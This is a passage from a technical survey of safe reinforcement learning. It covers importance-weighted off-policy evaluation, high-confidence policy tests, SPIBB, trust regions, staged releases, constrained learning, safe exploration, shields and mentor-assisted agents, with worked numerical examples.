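If the old policy chose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the new policy would do the reverse, the old policy's records can be reweighted so that each B counts nine times and each A one ninth. The average of the weighted rewards then estimates the new policy's average reward correctly on average, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one would take. If it never took B, the records contain nothing about B, and the estimate is generally too low.

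The weights make the estimate noisy. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%, the old policy earns 0.51 per round and the new one would earn 0.59. About 100 of the 1,000 records are of B, and because each counts nine times, a few chance successes among them shift the estimate a lot. The typical error is 0.067, almost as large as the 0.08 difference the operator wants to detect. Running the new policy for only 54 rounds would give an equally precise estimate.

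In a task with many steps, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If the two policies differ this much at each of ten steps, the new policy would choose B every time in 35% of its episodes. The old policy does so once in ten billion episodes, and the estimate would count that episode 3.5 billion times. Any realistic set of records will contain no such episode, so the estimate will almost always be far too low. Smaller changes are easier to evaluate. Raising the probability of B from 50% to 60% at every step multiplies the number of episodes needed by only about 1.5 in a ten-step task, but by about 50 in a 100-step task.

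In *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) reduce this growth by estimating how often the new policy would be in each state at each step, instead of weighting whole histories. However, in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that two popular alternatives to whole-episode weights can be just as noisy in fixed-length tasks, and worked out conditions under which they do better.

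Testing one policy requires less data than finding the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the records need to cover only the situations the tested policy would encounter.

### A test with a known chance of error

A new policy's estimated performance may exceed the baseline's by chance, so a safe test needs a lower confidence bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a complete procedure based on such a bound. The user sets a minimum performance, usually the baseline's, and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of wrongly accepting a policy that falls below it.

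1. The program sets aside one fifth of the recorded episodes for training and the rest for testing.
2. It searches the training data for the policy that looks best among those it predicts will pass the test.
3. It computes a lower bound on that policy's performance from the test data alone.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, and the baseline stays.

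Splitting the data guards against maximisation bias, which can arise because the search compares many policies. If the program tested even two policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the chance of error could double.

The bound itself comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Write $X_i$ for the weighted reward of episode $i$, scaled so that it is never negative. The program replaces every value above a limit $c$ with $c$, then takes the mean $\bar X_c$ and the standard deviation $s_c$ of the results. With $n$ test episodes, the bound is

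$$\bar X_c - s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Cutting off large values removes much of the noise in the estimate. It can only lower the estimate, so it cannot make a bad policy look good. The program chooses the cutoff $c$ on a separate 5% of the data, because the proof does not hold if $c$ is chosen to give the best result on the data used for the test.

In the example with options A and B, where one choice is a whole episode, the bound reaches the old policy's 0.51 only after about 7,000 test records if $\delta$ is 5%. An ordinary t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve, would need about 1,900. That assumption is false for small samples with a few huge weights, so the t-test has no strict guarantee. The bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has no strict guarantee either.

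Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The strict bound needed 900 episodes before it could approve an improvement, or 400 when the search also limited how far the new policy could move from the old one. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. With every method, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, although the user had allowed 5%. No bad policies passed in a small grid task or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

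Later work mostly tries to get more from the same records. *PERRY* (2025) computes confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling buses that can leave their fixed routes, trains a neural network to approximate the lower bound, then uses the network to improve the policy. If the network overestimates the bound, a bad policy can pass the test. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes rules for ordering stock, and a program replays each rule on past data and screens it with confidence intervals. Replay needs no importance weights if customer demand doesn't depend on the shop's orders and the shop recorded the demand it couldn't meet.

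### Keeping the baseline's behaviour where data are scarce

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes SPIBB, a method that decides action by action instead. SPIBB counts how often the records contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

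Suppose the baseline chooses four actions with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the records contain too few examples of the last two. The new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for those two actions and assigns the remaining 80% to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

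$$\frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}\;-\;\hat G$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat G$ the gain predicted from the data. The bound does not multiply weights over an episode, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the task. But it is extremely loose. The paper's grid task has 25 squares, four actions, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1. With $N$ at 20 and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula allows a loss of about 128, although the baseline earns only 0.4. Ruling out any loss when the predicted gain is 0.2 would take about 8 million records of each action in each state.

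SPIBB worked far better than the bound suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records and trained a policy on each. Ordinary learning from records beat the baseline on average, but it quite often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the records contained them only once or twice, and a lucky result made them look excellent. SPIBB could not act on such results, and even the worst 1% of its policies generally performed at least as well as the baseline.

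A variant may take rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. It has no guarantee, yet it was safer and better than the guaranteed version in most of the tests. The guaranteed version did slightly better when the records came from random behaviour. Ordinary learning beat both versions when the baseline was very poor and there were few records, because almost any change was an improvement.

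Laroche and colleagues also tried SPIBB with a neural network on a simulated helicopter, with counts estimated from the similarity between situations. An ordinary network trained on the same records did worse than the baseline on average. With $N$ at 8 or more, SPIBB beat the baseline both on average and in the worst tenth of the runs. The theorem covers small tasks with exact counts, so only the experiment supports this result.

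Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, note that users generally set the threshold by hand because the theory requires so much data. Their method needs less data because it pools records. On an icy grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. They also discard actions that the best policy could never need. These two steps cut the data required by several orders of magnitude while keeping the same guarantee. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a filter that blocks actions likely to lead to states known to be unsafe. The filter improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

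### Limiting the size of each change

Trust-region methods compare each policy with the one before it, rather than with a fixed baseline, and limit how much the policy can change in one update. The limit is necessary because the agent evaluates an update on the states that its old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove how much this can matter. Let $D$ be the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any state, and $\varepsilon$ the most that any action's value can differ from the old policy's average in that state. If $L$ is the performance that the agent predicts from the old states, the true performance is at least

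$$L-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

The predicted gain is at most $2\varepsilon D/(1-\gamma)$, so the formula can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, that limit is about half a percentage point, so an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time could rise to no more than about 40.5%.

Steps this small make learning too slow for practical use. TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues actually ran, therefore uses a hand-set limit, applies it to the average change over states instead of the largest, and estimates action values from samples. The proof does not hold with these changes. TRPO still tended to improve steadily in their experiments, but an operator has no guarantee that the next policy will be no worse.

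*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) confirmed that TRPO stays within its limit. PPO, the simpler method that trained the Craftax agent, does so only when the optimisation is run in certain ways. A policy can also get worse while staying within the limit. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) measured the true reward after individual updates on simulated robots. Early in training, updates that raised the predicted reward also tended to raise the true reward. Later, with the usual amount of data, they often lowered it. Using much more data largely corrected this for TRPO but not for PPO.

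Language models widen the gap between proof and practice because their answers can run to thousands of tokens and training usually doesn't discount later ones. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without discounting, the original theory permits no update. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* of a 4,096-token answer with a tiny policy change at each token. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. Their new bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8, which is still too large to guarantee anything in that example. They also propose leaving an entire answer out of training if the policy has changed too much at any one of its tokens.

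Even if a limit on the loss from each update holds, small losses can accumulate until the policy performs far worse than the original baseline. A hundred updates that each reduce performance by 1% leave the agent with about 37% of its starting performance. The operator therefore still has to compare the final policy with the original baseline.

### Using the estimates during learning

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) combines off-policy evaluation with a loss budget. Before each episode, the agent picks the most promising policy and checks the budget using pessimistic off-policy estimates of the returns of that policy and all earlier ones. The agent can therefore try a promising policy before showing that it is better than the baseline, because earlier gains can offset a possible loss.

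The agent pools the episodes from every policy it has run, which keeps the weights smaller. In the example above, each record of B counted nine times because the old policy rarely chose B. If half the records came from a policy that chose B 90% of the time, B would make up half the pool and each record of it would count only 1.8 times.

Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limit, and that its regret grows at the same rate as without one. The proof requires that all the policies the agent might choose overlap enough in their behaviour. It also uses confidence intervals so wide that on the car task the agent needed more than 5,000 episodes to learn. For the main experiment they capped the intervals by hand, so the proof no longer applied. The agent still never broke the limit, which in that experiment allowed it to lose up to half the baseline's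 reward.

For neural networks, the researchers replace importance weights with a learned value estimate and judge its uncertainty by resampling the data or training several networks. When learning to balance a pole on a cart, an ordinary agent fell far below the limit at first, while the cautious agent stayed close to the baseline and still reached the maximum reward. On two simulated robots, the cautious agent kept within the limit most of the time, but only after the researchers tightened the limit to allow for estimates that were too high. Each result averages only a few runs, and none of these versions has the full guarantee.

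### Staged release

Records can show that a policy is worth trying, but live use tests it more directly. In a staged release, the operator sends a small, randomly chosen share of the traffic to the new policy and the rest to the old one. On dates fixed in advance, the operator compares the two groups, then raises the share, holds it or returns everyone to the old policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents a method that automates a related decision, using upper and lower confidence bounds to choose when to deploy a new model.

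Randomly assigning visitors to the old or new policy removes the need for importance weights, and a holiday or a price change affects both groups alike. Giving the new policy only a small share of visitors also limits the loss, even without an estimate of the policy's value. If rewards are never negative and the groups don't affect each other, a new policy that serves 1% of visitors can lose at most about 1% of the reward the old policy would earn by serving everyone.

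If the new policy gets a very small share of the traffic, a problem can take a long time to detect. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, and the old policy sells to 5% of them and the new one to 4.5%. With 1% of the traffic, the new policy loses 35 sales in a week, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the problem 64% of the time. With 5% of the traffic, it loses 175 sales, and the test almost always detects the problem. A full release would lose 3,500 sales and leave no group for comparison.

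The absence of an alarm is therefore a poor reason to raise the share. A stricter rule raises it only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is above zero, or below zero by less than a small loss that the operator has agreed to accept. If the evidence is unclear, the share stays the same.

A program can switch back to the old policy automatically when sales, errors or complaints cross a threshold that the operator set before the release. This works only if the old policy is still ready to run and can handle whatever state the new one leaves behind, such as empty shelves in a shop.

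### Slow learning, repeated tests and delayed harm

Critics object that such tests delay good policies. In the example with options A and B, the strict test requires about 8,750 records in all, and the operator gives up about 700 in reward while collecting them. If the new policy had been worse by the same amount, deploying it immediately would have lost about 700. Waiting is therefore most useful when many candidates are bad, or when a bad one could do far more harm than a good one could bring benefit.

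A new policy only has to beat the baseline, and *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) cites work showing that a provably better policy can be fundamentally easier to find than the best one. Improving the policy in stages also helps, because better policies produce data that is more useful for testing still better ones. When Thomas and colleagues let their program deploy each policy that passed and gather new data with it, the car's score after 200 episodes was between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with about 0.60 when all the data came from the original policy. Some exploration is still necessary for actions that no policy in use takes.

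Repeated tests create a different risk, since a bad policy may eventually pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues first stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ tests was at most $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error allowed in each test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. If those tests were independent and each had the full 5% chance of error, there would be a 64% chance that at least one bad policy passed.

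An operator who plans 20 tests can set $\delta$ to 0.25% for each, which keeps the total at 5%. Each test then needs only 1.8 times as much data, because the bound depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. Each test should also use fresh data. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues instead kept the old test data so that each new test had more episodes, although those data had already influenced which policies were tested. They expected the resulting error to be small, but the strict guarantee held only until the first change of policy.

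If the operator wants to look at the results at any time, a confidence sequence can replace the ordinary interval. Its limits $L_t$ and $U_t$ contain the true value $v$ at every moment at once:

$$P\big(L_t\le v\le U_t\ \text{for all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) applies confidence sequences to the values of policies in contextual bandits. These sequences give wider intervals than methods that allow only one check at a fixed sample size. *SLOACI* (2025) compares a narrower version, valid only once the sample is large, with a wider one that is valid from the start, and recommends the wider one for experiments with few stages. With a confidence sequence, an operator can safely check one policy's results often, but an operator who tests many policies still has to divide the permitted error among them.

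No adjustment of this kind helps if the harm is missing from the data. A shop that raises its prices may earn more for a month but lose its customers over the following year. Laroche and colleagues point out that outcomes in farming and medicine may take years to appear, and that a bad policy installed on many separate devices can stay in use for a long time because nobody can update them quickly.

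Operators can extend the test, track early signs such as complaints and cancelled accounts, and keep a small random group on the old policy for months after the rest switch. With 1% of customers in that group, the shop would give up little of the new policy's gain and could still compare how many customers return after a year. These measures work only if the early signs predict the later harm or the operator can tolerate waiting for the harm to appear. Waiting means that the other 99% of customers spend a year under the new policy before the comparison shows a difference.

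## Preventing losses that cannot be recovered

Staged releases and loss budgets don't help if a single action destroys a robot or kills a patient. A staged release relies on the operator being able to go back to the old policy, and a loss budget relies on making up the agent's losses by running the baseline policy. Most regret guarantees assume that no action does permanent damage. In a bandit problem, every option is still available in the next round, and in a task with episodes, a reset undoes the damage. For tasks without resets, the usual assumption is ergodicity, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems don't satisfy this assumption, because they would break before the agent had explored enough.

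### Two unlabelled levers

Suppose a machine earns 0.2 per step and has two unlabelled levers. One permanently raises its earnings to 1 per step, and the other permanently stops it. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that pulls neither lever earns 200, while an agent that pulls one at random at once earns either 1,000 or nothing. An agent that knew which lever to pull would earn 1,000, so regret is 800 for the agent that never pulls and 500 on average for the one that pulls at random.

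Until the first pull, the machine behaves the same whichever lever is good, so the agent learns nothing by waiting. After a wrong pull, the agent knows which lever is good but can no longer use that knowledge. Any learning algorithm therefore has regret of at least $T/2$ over $T$ steps, averaged over the two possible machines, however large $T$ is.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It notes that some published guarantees avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent that has stopped the machine performs perfectly from then on, because no policy could earn anything.

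Small risks also add up. If each exploratory action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the task, an agent has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 of them.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any neglected course of action might turn out better. They proved that, unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, every event the agent could cause eventually either happens or moves permanently out of its reach. An agent that could destroy itself therefore eventually either does so or becomes so restricted that it no longer can. The theorem does not apply to agents that settle for less than the best performance, or to agents that can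 rule out some environments in advance. Ruling out environments requires knowledge that the agent did not get by trial and error.

### A limit on expected cost

An operator can at least tell the agent what counts as harm. In a constrained decision process, each step returns a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, and $d$ for the highest cost the operator accepts. The agent's task is

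$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

The most common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below.

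The penalty $\lambda$ on each collision rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Suppose a robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 per episode and 2 collisions on average, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and no collisions. The limit is 1 collision per episode, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and its step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Even with the penalty, driving fast is worth more than driving slowly until $\lambda$ reaches 2. That takes 20 episodes and about 40 collisions, twice the permitted number. The robot then alternates between fast and slow episodes, because each slow episode lowers $\lambda$ and makes driving fast worth more again. In the long run it averages exactly 1 collision per episode, but it still breaks the limit in every second episode.

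Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that most guarantees for such methods let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones in this way. Driving very carefully tomorrow doesn't undo today's crash. They count only the excess in each episode,

$$\sum_{k}\max\{J_c(\pi_k)-d,\,0\}$$

which in the example keeps growing by 1 every two episodes. Their own algorithm adds terms that damp the swings, and they prove that this sum then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof covers tasks small enough to list every state, and it still allows violations early on.

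The swings are worse with a neural network because its behaviour changes gradually. The penalty keeps rising while the agent is still adjusting, so the agent becomes too cautious, the penalty falls too far, and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made the multiplier respond to the current excess and its trend as well as to the accumulated total, which reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a cycle of violations and excessive caution, and *CSPO* (2026) illustrates how an agent that starts outside the limit can overshoot on its way back.

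Even an agent that keeps to the limit may cause disasters at a steady rate. If the limit $d$ is 0.01 fatal crashes per episode, it allows about ten crashes in 1,000 episodes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore argues for a limit of zero where a violation means a wrecked robot or a road accident. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out any violation. But an agent can respect a limit of zero from its first step only if it already knows some safe actions.

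### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning settings such as a robot's speed, starts from at least one setting that the operator knows to be safe. It also assumes that safety changes gradually from one setting to the next. Write $h$ for the required safety level, $\ell(x)$ for the lower end of the confidence interval for the safety of setting $x$, and $L$ for the most that safety can change per unit of distance. As the version in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) puts it, a new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

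$$\ell(x)-L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ge h$$

The agent then considers the settings in the safe set that might be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the set. Of these, it tries the setting it is most uncertain about, updates the intervals and repeats.

Suppose an agent drives a cart that starts to brake 2 metres before a drop. At a speed of $v$ metres per second the cart needs $0.5v^2$ metres to stop, so any speed below 2 is safe, but the agent doesn't have this formula. It starts with two facts. A speed of 1 is safe, and the distance between the stopped cart and the drop changes by at most 3 metres for each change of 1 metre per second in speed. On each run the agent tries the highest speed it can prove safe, then measures that distance exactly.

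| Speed tried | Distance left (metres) | Highest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.79 |
| 1.79 | 0.39 | 1.92 |
| 1.92 | 0.15 | 1.97 |

After the first trial, the agent has 1.50 metres to spare, so it can go 0.50 faster (1.50 divided by 3). The speed increases get smaller as the cart gets closer to the drop, so its speed approaches 2 and never exceeds it. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the agent would have to subtract that amount from the distance to spare, and the speed would level off near 1.90.

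*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies the same idea to robot controllers that must meet several safety conditions at once. One weakness of SafeOpt is that it enlarges its safe set in every direction, even those already known to be worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proposes a method that expands the safe set only towards settings that could still be the best.

In a task with many states, a state that is safe in itself can still trap the agent. For example, a rover may be able to drive into a crater but not out of it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore extends the method to avoid actions that could leave the agent stuck. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the definition, which requires that the agent be able to reach a new state and return from it along a safe path.

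### Shields and recovery policies

A shield checks every action before the agent takes it and blocks those that are unsafe according to a model of the task. The filter that Galesloot and colleagues added to learning from records is one example. To build a shield, a program first marks the states that count as failure. It then marks any state from which every action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield blocks every action that might lead to a marked state.

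Suppose a warehouse robot is in a corridor that ends in a staircase. It moves one square at a time but may slide one square further. The shield therefore blocks forward moves from the last two squares before the stairs. If part of the corridor slopes so steeply that the robot would roll down whatever it did, the shield also treats the slope as unsafe and blocks the move onto it.

A recovery policy is a second policy that takes over when danger is near and steers the agent back to safety. It can be useful when no single action is enough, as when a drone has lost height and needs several seconds to climb. The policy has to take over early enough for the recovery to succeed, so the agent needs to estimate the probability of failure from each state. If it learns that estimate from data, the data have to include failures or near misses, which may come from old records or a simulator.

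Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine an action check with a fallback policy. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that the operator trusts to be safe. At step $t$, the agent may take its own action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,Q(s,a)<d$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost so far in the episode, $\gamma$ discounts later costs, and $Q(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a$ and then following the cautious policy. If the condition fails, the agent follows the cautious policy instead.

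For example, ignoring the discount, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has used up 4. Its model predicts a further cost of 3, and the allowance for errors in the model is 4. The total is 11, which exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. Once more data has reduced the allowance to 1, the total is 8 and the agent may proceed.

The agent practises in its learned model. Each practice run ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a final reward equal to the lowest return that policy could be expected to get from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain helps the agent show that more policies are safe. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the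 number of episodes.

### Asking a mentor

A person who knows which lever is which could solve the lever problem with one answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Write $\mu_t(x,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at step $t$. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is how far that chance falls below the mentor's:

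$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as $T$ grows. This is far stricter than the usual goal of a low average. A thousand mistakes in a million steps is an average of 0.1%, but one fatal mistake is enough.

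Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent that asks its mentor for help ever more rarely has a worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor never fails. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and $L$ (defined below) equal to 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But if half the guesses are wrong, the agent's chance of surviving is about 4 in a million.

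The positive result therefore needs further assumptions. The main one is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

A 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably calls for the same response as a 3.1 mm spot. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some classes, the situations must vary somewhat at random as well.

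The algorithm has three parts:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one with a high weight.
2. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
3. Before acting, it looks for an earlier answer in which the mentor recommended the same action in a similar situation. If it finds none, it asks.

The random questions make mistakes rare, and the similarity check makes each mistake unlikely to be fatal. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, regret is at most on the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\ln T$, and the number of questions is at most on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

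The 2025 paper extends this to tasks in which actions change later states and nothing ever resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that pulls the wrong lever gets no credit for doing its best afterwards. Both the lost reward and the number of questions are at most of the order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again apart from logarithms. With constants left out too, the second bound gives these figures:

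| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These are upper limits, but they suggest that a robot with a camera, whose images contain thousands of numbers, would need help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also acknowledge that the algorithm must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Nobody knows how to do that reliably. The agent is also only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, so it will be careless if the mentor is.

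Cohen and colleagues designed a different agent, Mentee, which is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more that way. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple test environment where mistakes could be permanent, it outperformed both its weak mentor and agents that explored for themselves.

### Violations during training

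An agent may cause many accidents while learning a safe policy. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks, was an early attempt to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes during learning. Researchers still use its tasks, but scores are hard to compare across them. *SB-TRPO* reports that an agent must incur a violation cost of about 17 before making progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a task called PointPush, and well below 1 on tasks that limit speed.

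Better control of the penalty reduces violations but does not eliminate them. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the disturbances that make costs drift during training and correct the multiplier for them. On standard benchmark tasks, this reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. The method starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, so it deliberately permits some violations early in training.

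SOOPER came closer to preventing unrecoverable losses. Wendl and colleagues compared four methods on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy had learned. Only SOOPER kept its cost within the limit throughout training on all five. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

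These costs are averages over multiple runs (128 in most of the simulations), so a single run could have exceeded the limit. Hitting a tyre also doesn't end the task. The experiments therefore support a claim about average harm, which is weaker than claiming that the agent never makes a fatal mistake.

Recent theoretical guarantees differ in whether they cover the agent's first steps. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, violations occur only in an initial estimation phase. This helps if the agent can recover from violations, but an agent that can die may do so in that phase. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers every policy the agent tries, including the first, so the agent must start from a safe one. As with repeated tests of new policies, the designer must divide the permitted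 chance of error among the rounds of training.

### Too little caution and too much

All these guarantees depend on the knowledge built into them. Suppose the engineer tuning the cart had set $L$ to 1 instead of 3. After the first trial, with 1.50 metres to spare, SafeOpt would have classified a speed of 2.5 as safe. The cart needs more than 3 metres to stop from that speed, so it would have gone over the edge on its second trial. The warehouse shield fails in the same way if someone waxes the floor and the robot slides two squares further instead of one.

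Engineers may have no good way to choose such a number. SafeOpt's confidence intervals usually depend on another measure of how irregular the unknown function can be, its norm in a particular space of functions. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot currently derive a limit on this norm from what they typically know, so they cannot ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice. It cites experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. SOOPER's proof also assumes a known limit on this norm, and the tested version replaces the model in the proof with a group of neural networks. Its good results are evidence that the method works on the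 tasks tested, but the proof does not cover that version.

Choosing a very large $L$ avoids this danger but may stop the agent from learning. If the cart's speed can change only in steps of 0.1 and $L$ is 30, the agent needs 3 metres to spare before it can try the next speed. It has only 1.50 metres, so it stays at a speed of 1 permanently. Even the correct $L$ can rule out the best policy. If the drop is a narrow gap that a much faster cart would clear, SafeOpt will never try that speed, because it would first have to try speeds at which the cart falls in.

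An operator can compare the value lost through caution with the cost of better information. In the lever example, an agent that never pulls gives up 800 over 1,000 steps. An operator who would otherwise never let the agent pull a lever could therefore pay an engineer up to 800 to open the machine and label the levers, without ending up worse off.

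## What learning systems have lost and gained in real use

In most published field cases, an agent's mistakes do little harm. For example, a room gets too warm, a viewer skips a video, or a programmer ignores a suggestion. Operators could tolerate such mistakes, yet they still restricted what the agents could do. The results show fairly clearly what the agents eventually gained, but much less clearly what they lost in their first days and weeks.

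### Heating and cooling

An untrained agent could take decades to learn to run a building. *Gnu-RL* (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2020) cites an agent that needed 5 million steps to match an ordinary feedback controller on a simulated system, which is 47.5 years at five minutes per step. Even an agent that had first copied an expert controller could need another year of simulated practice.

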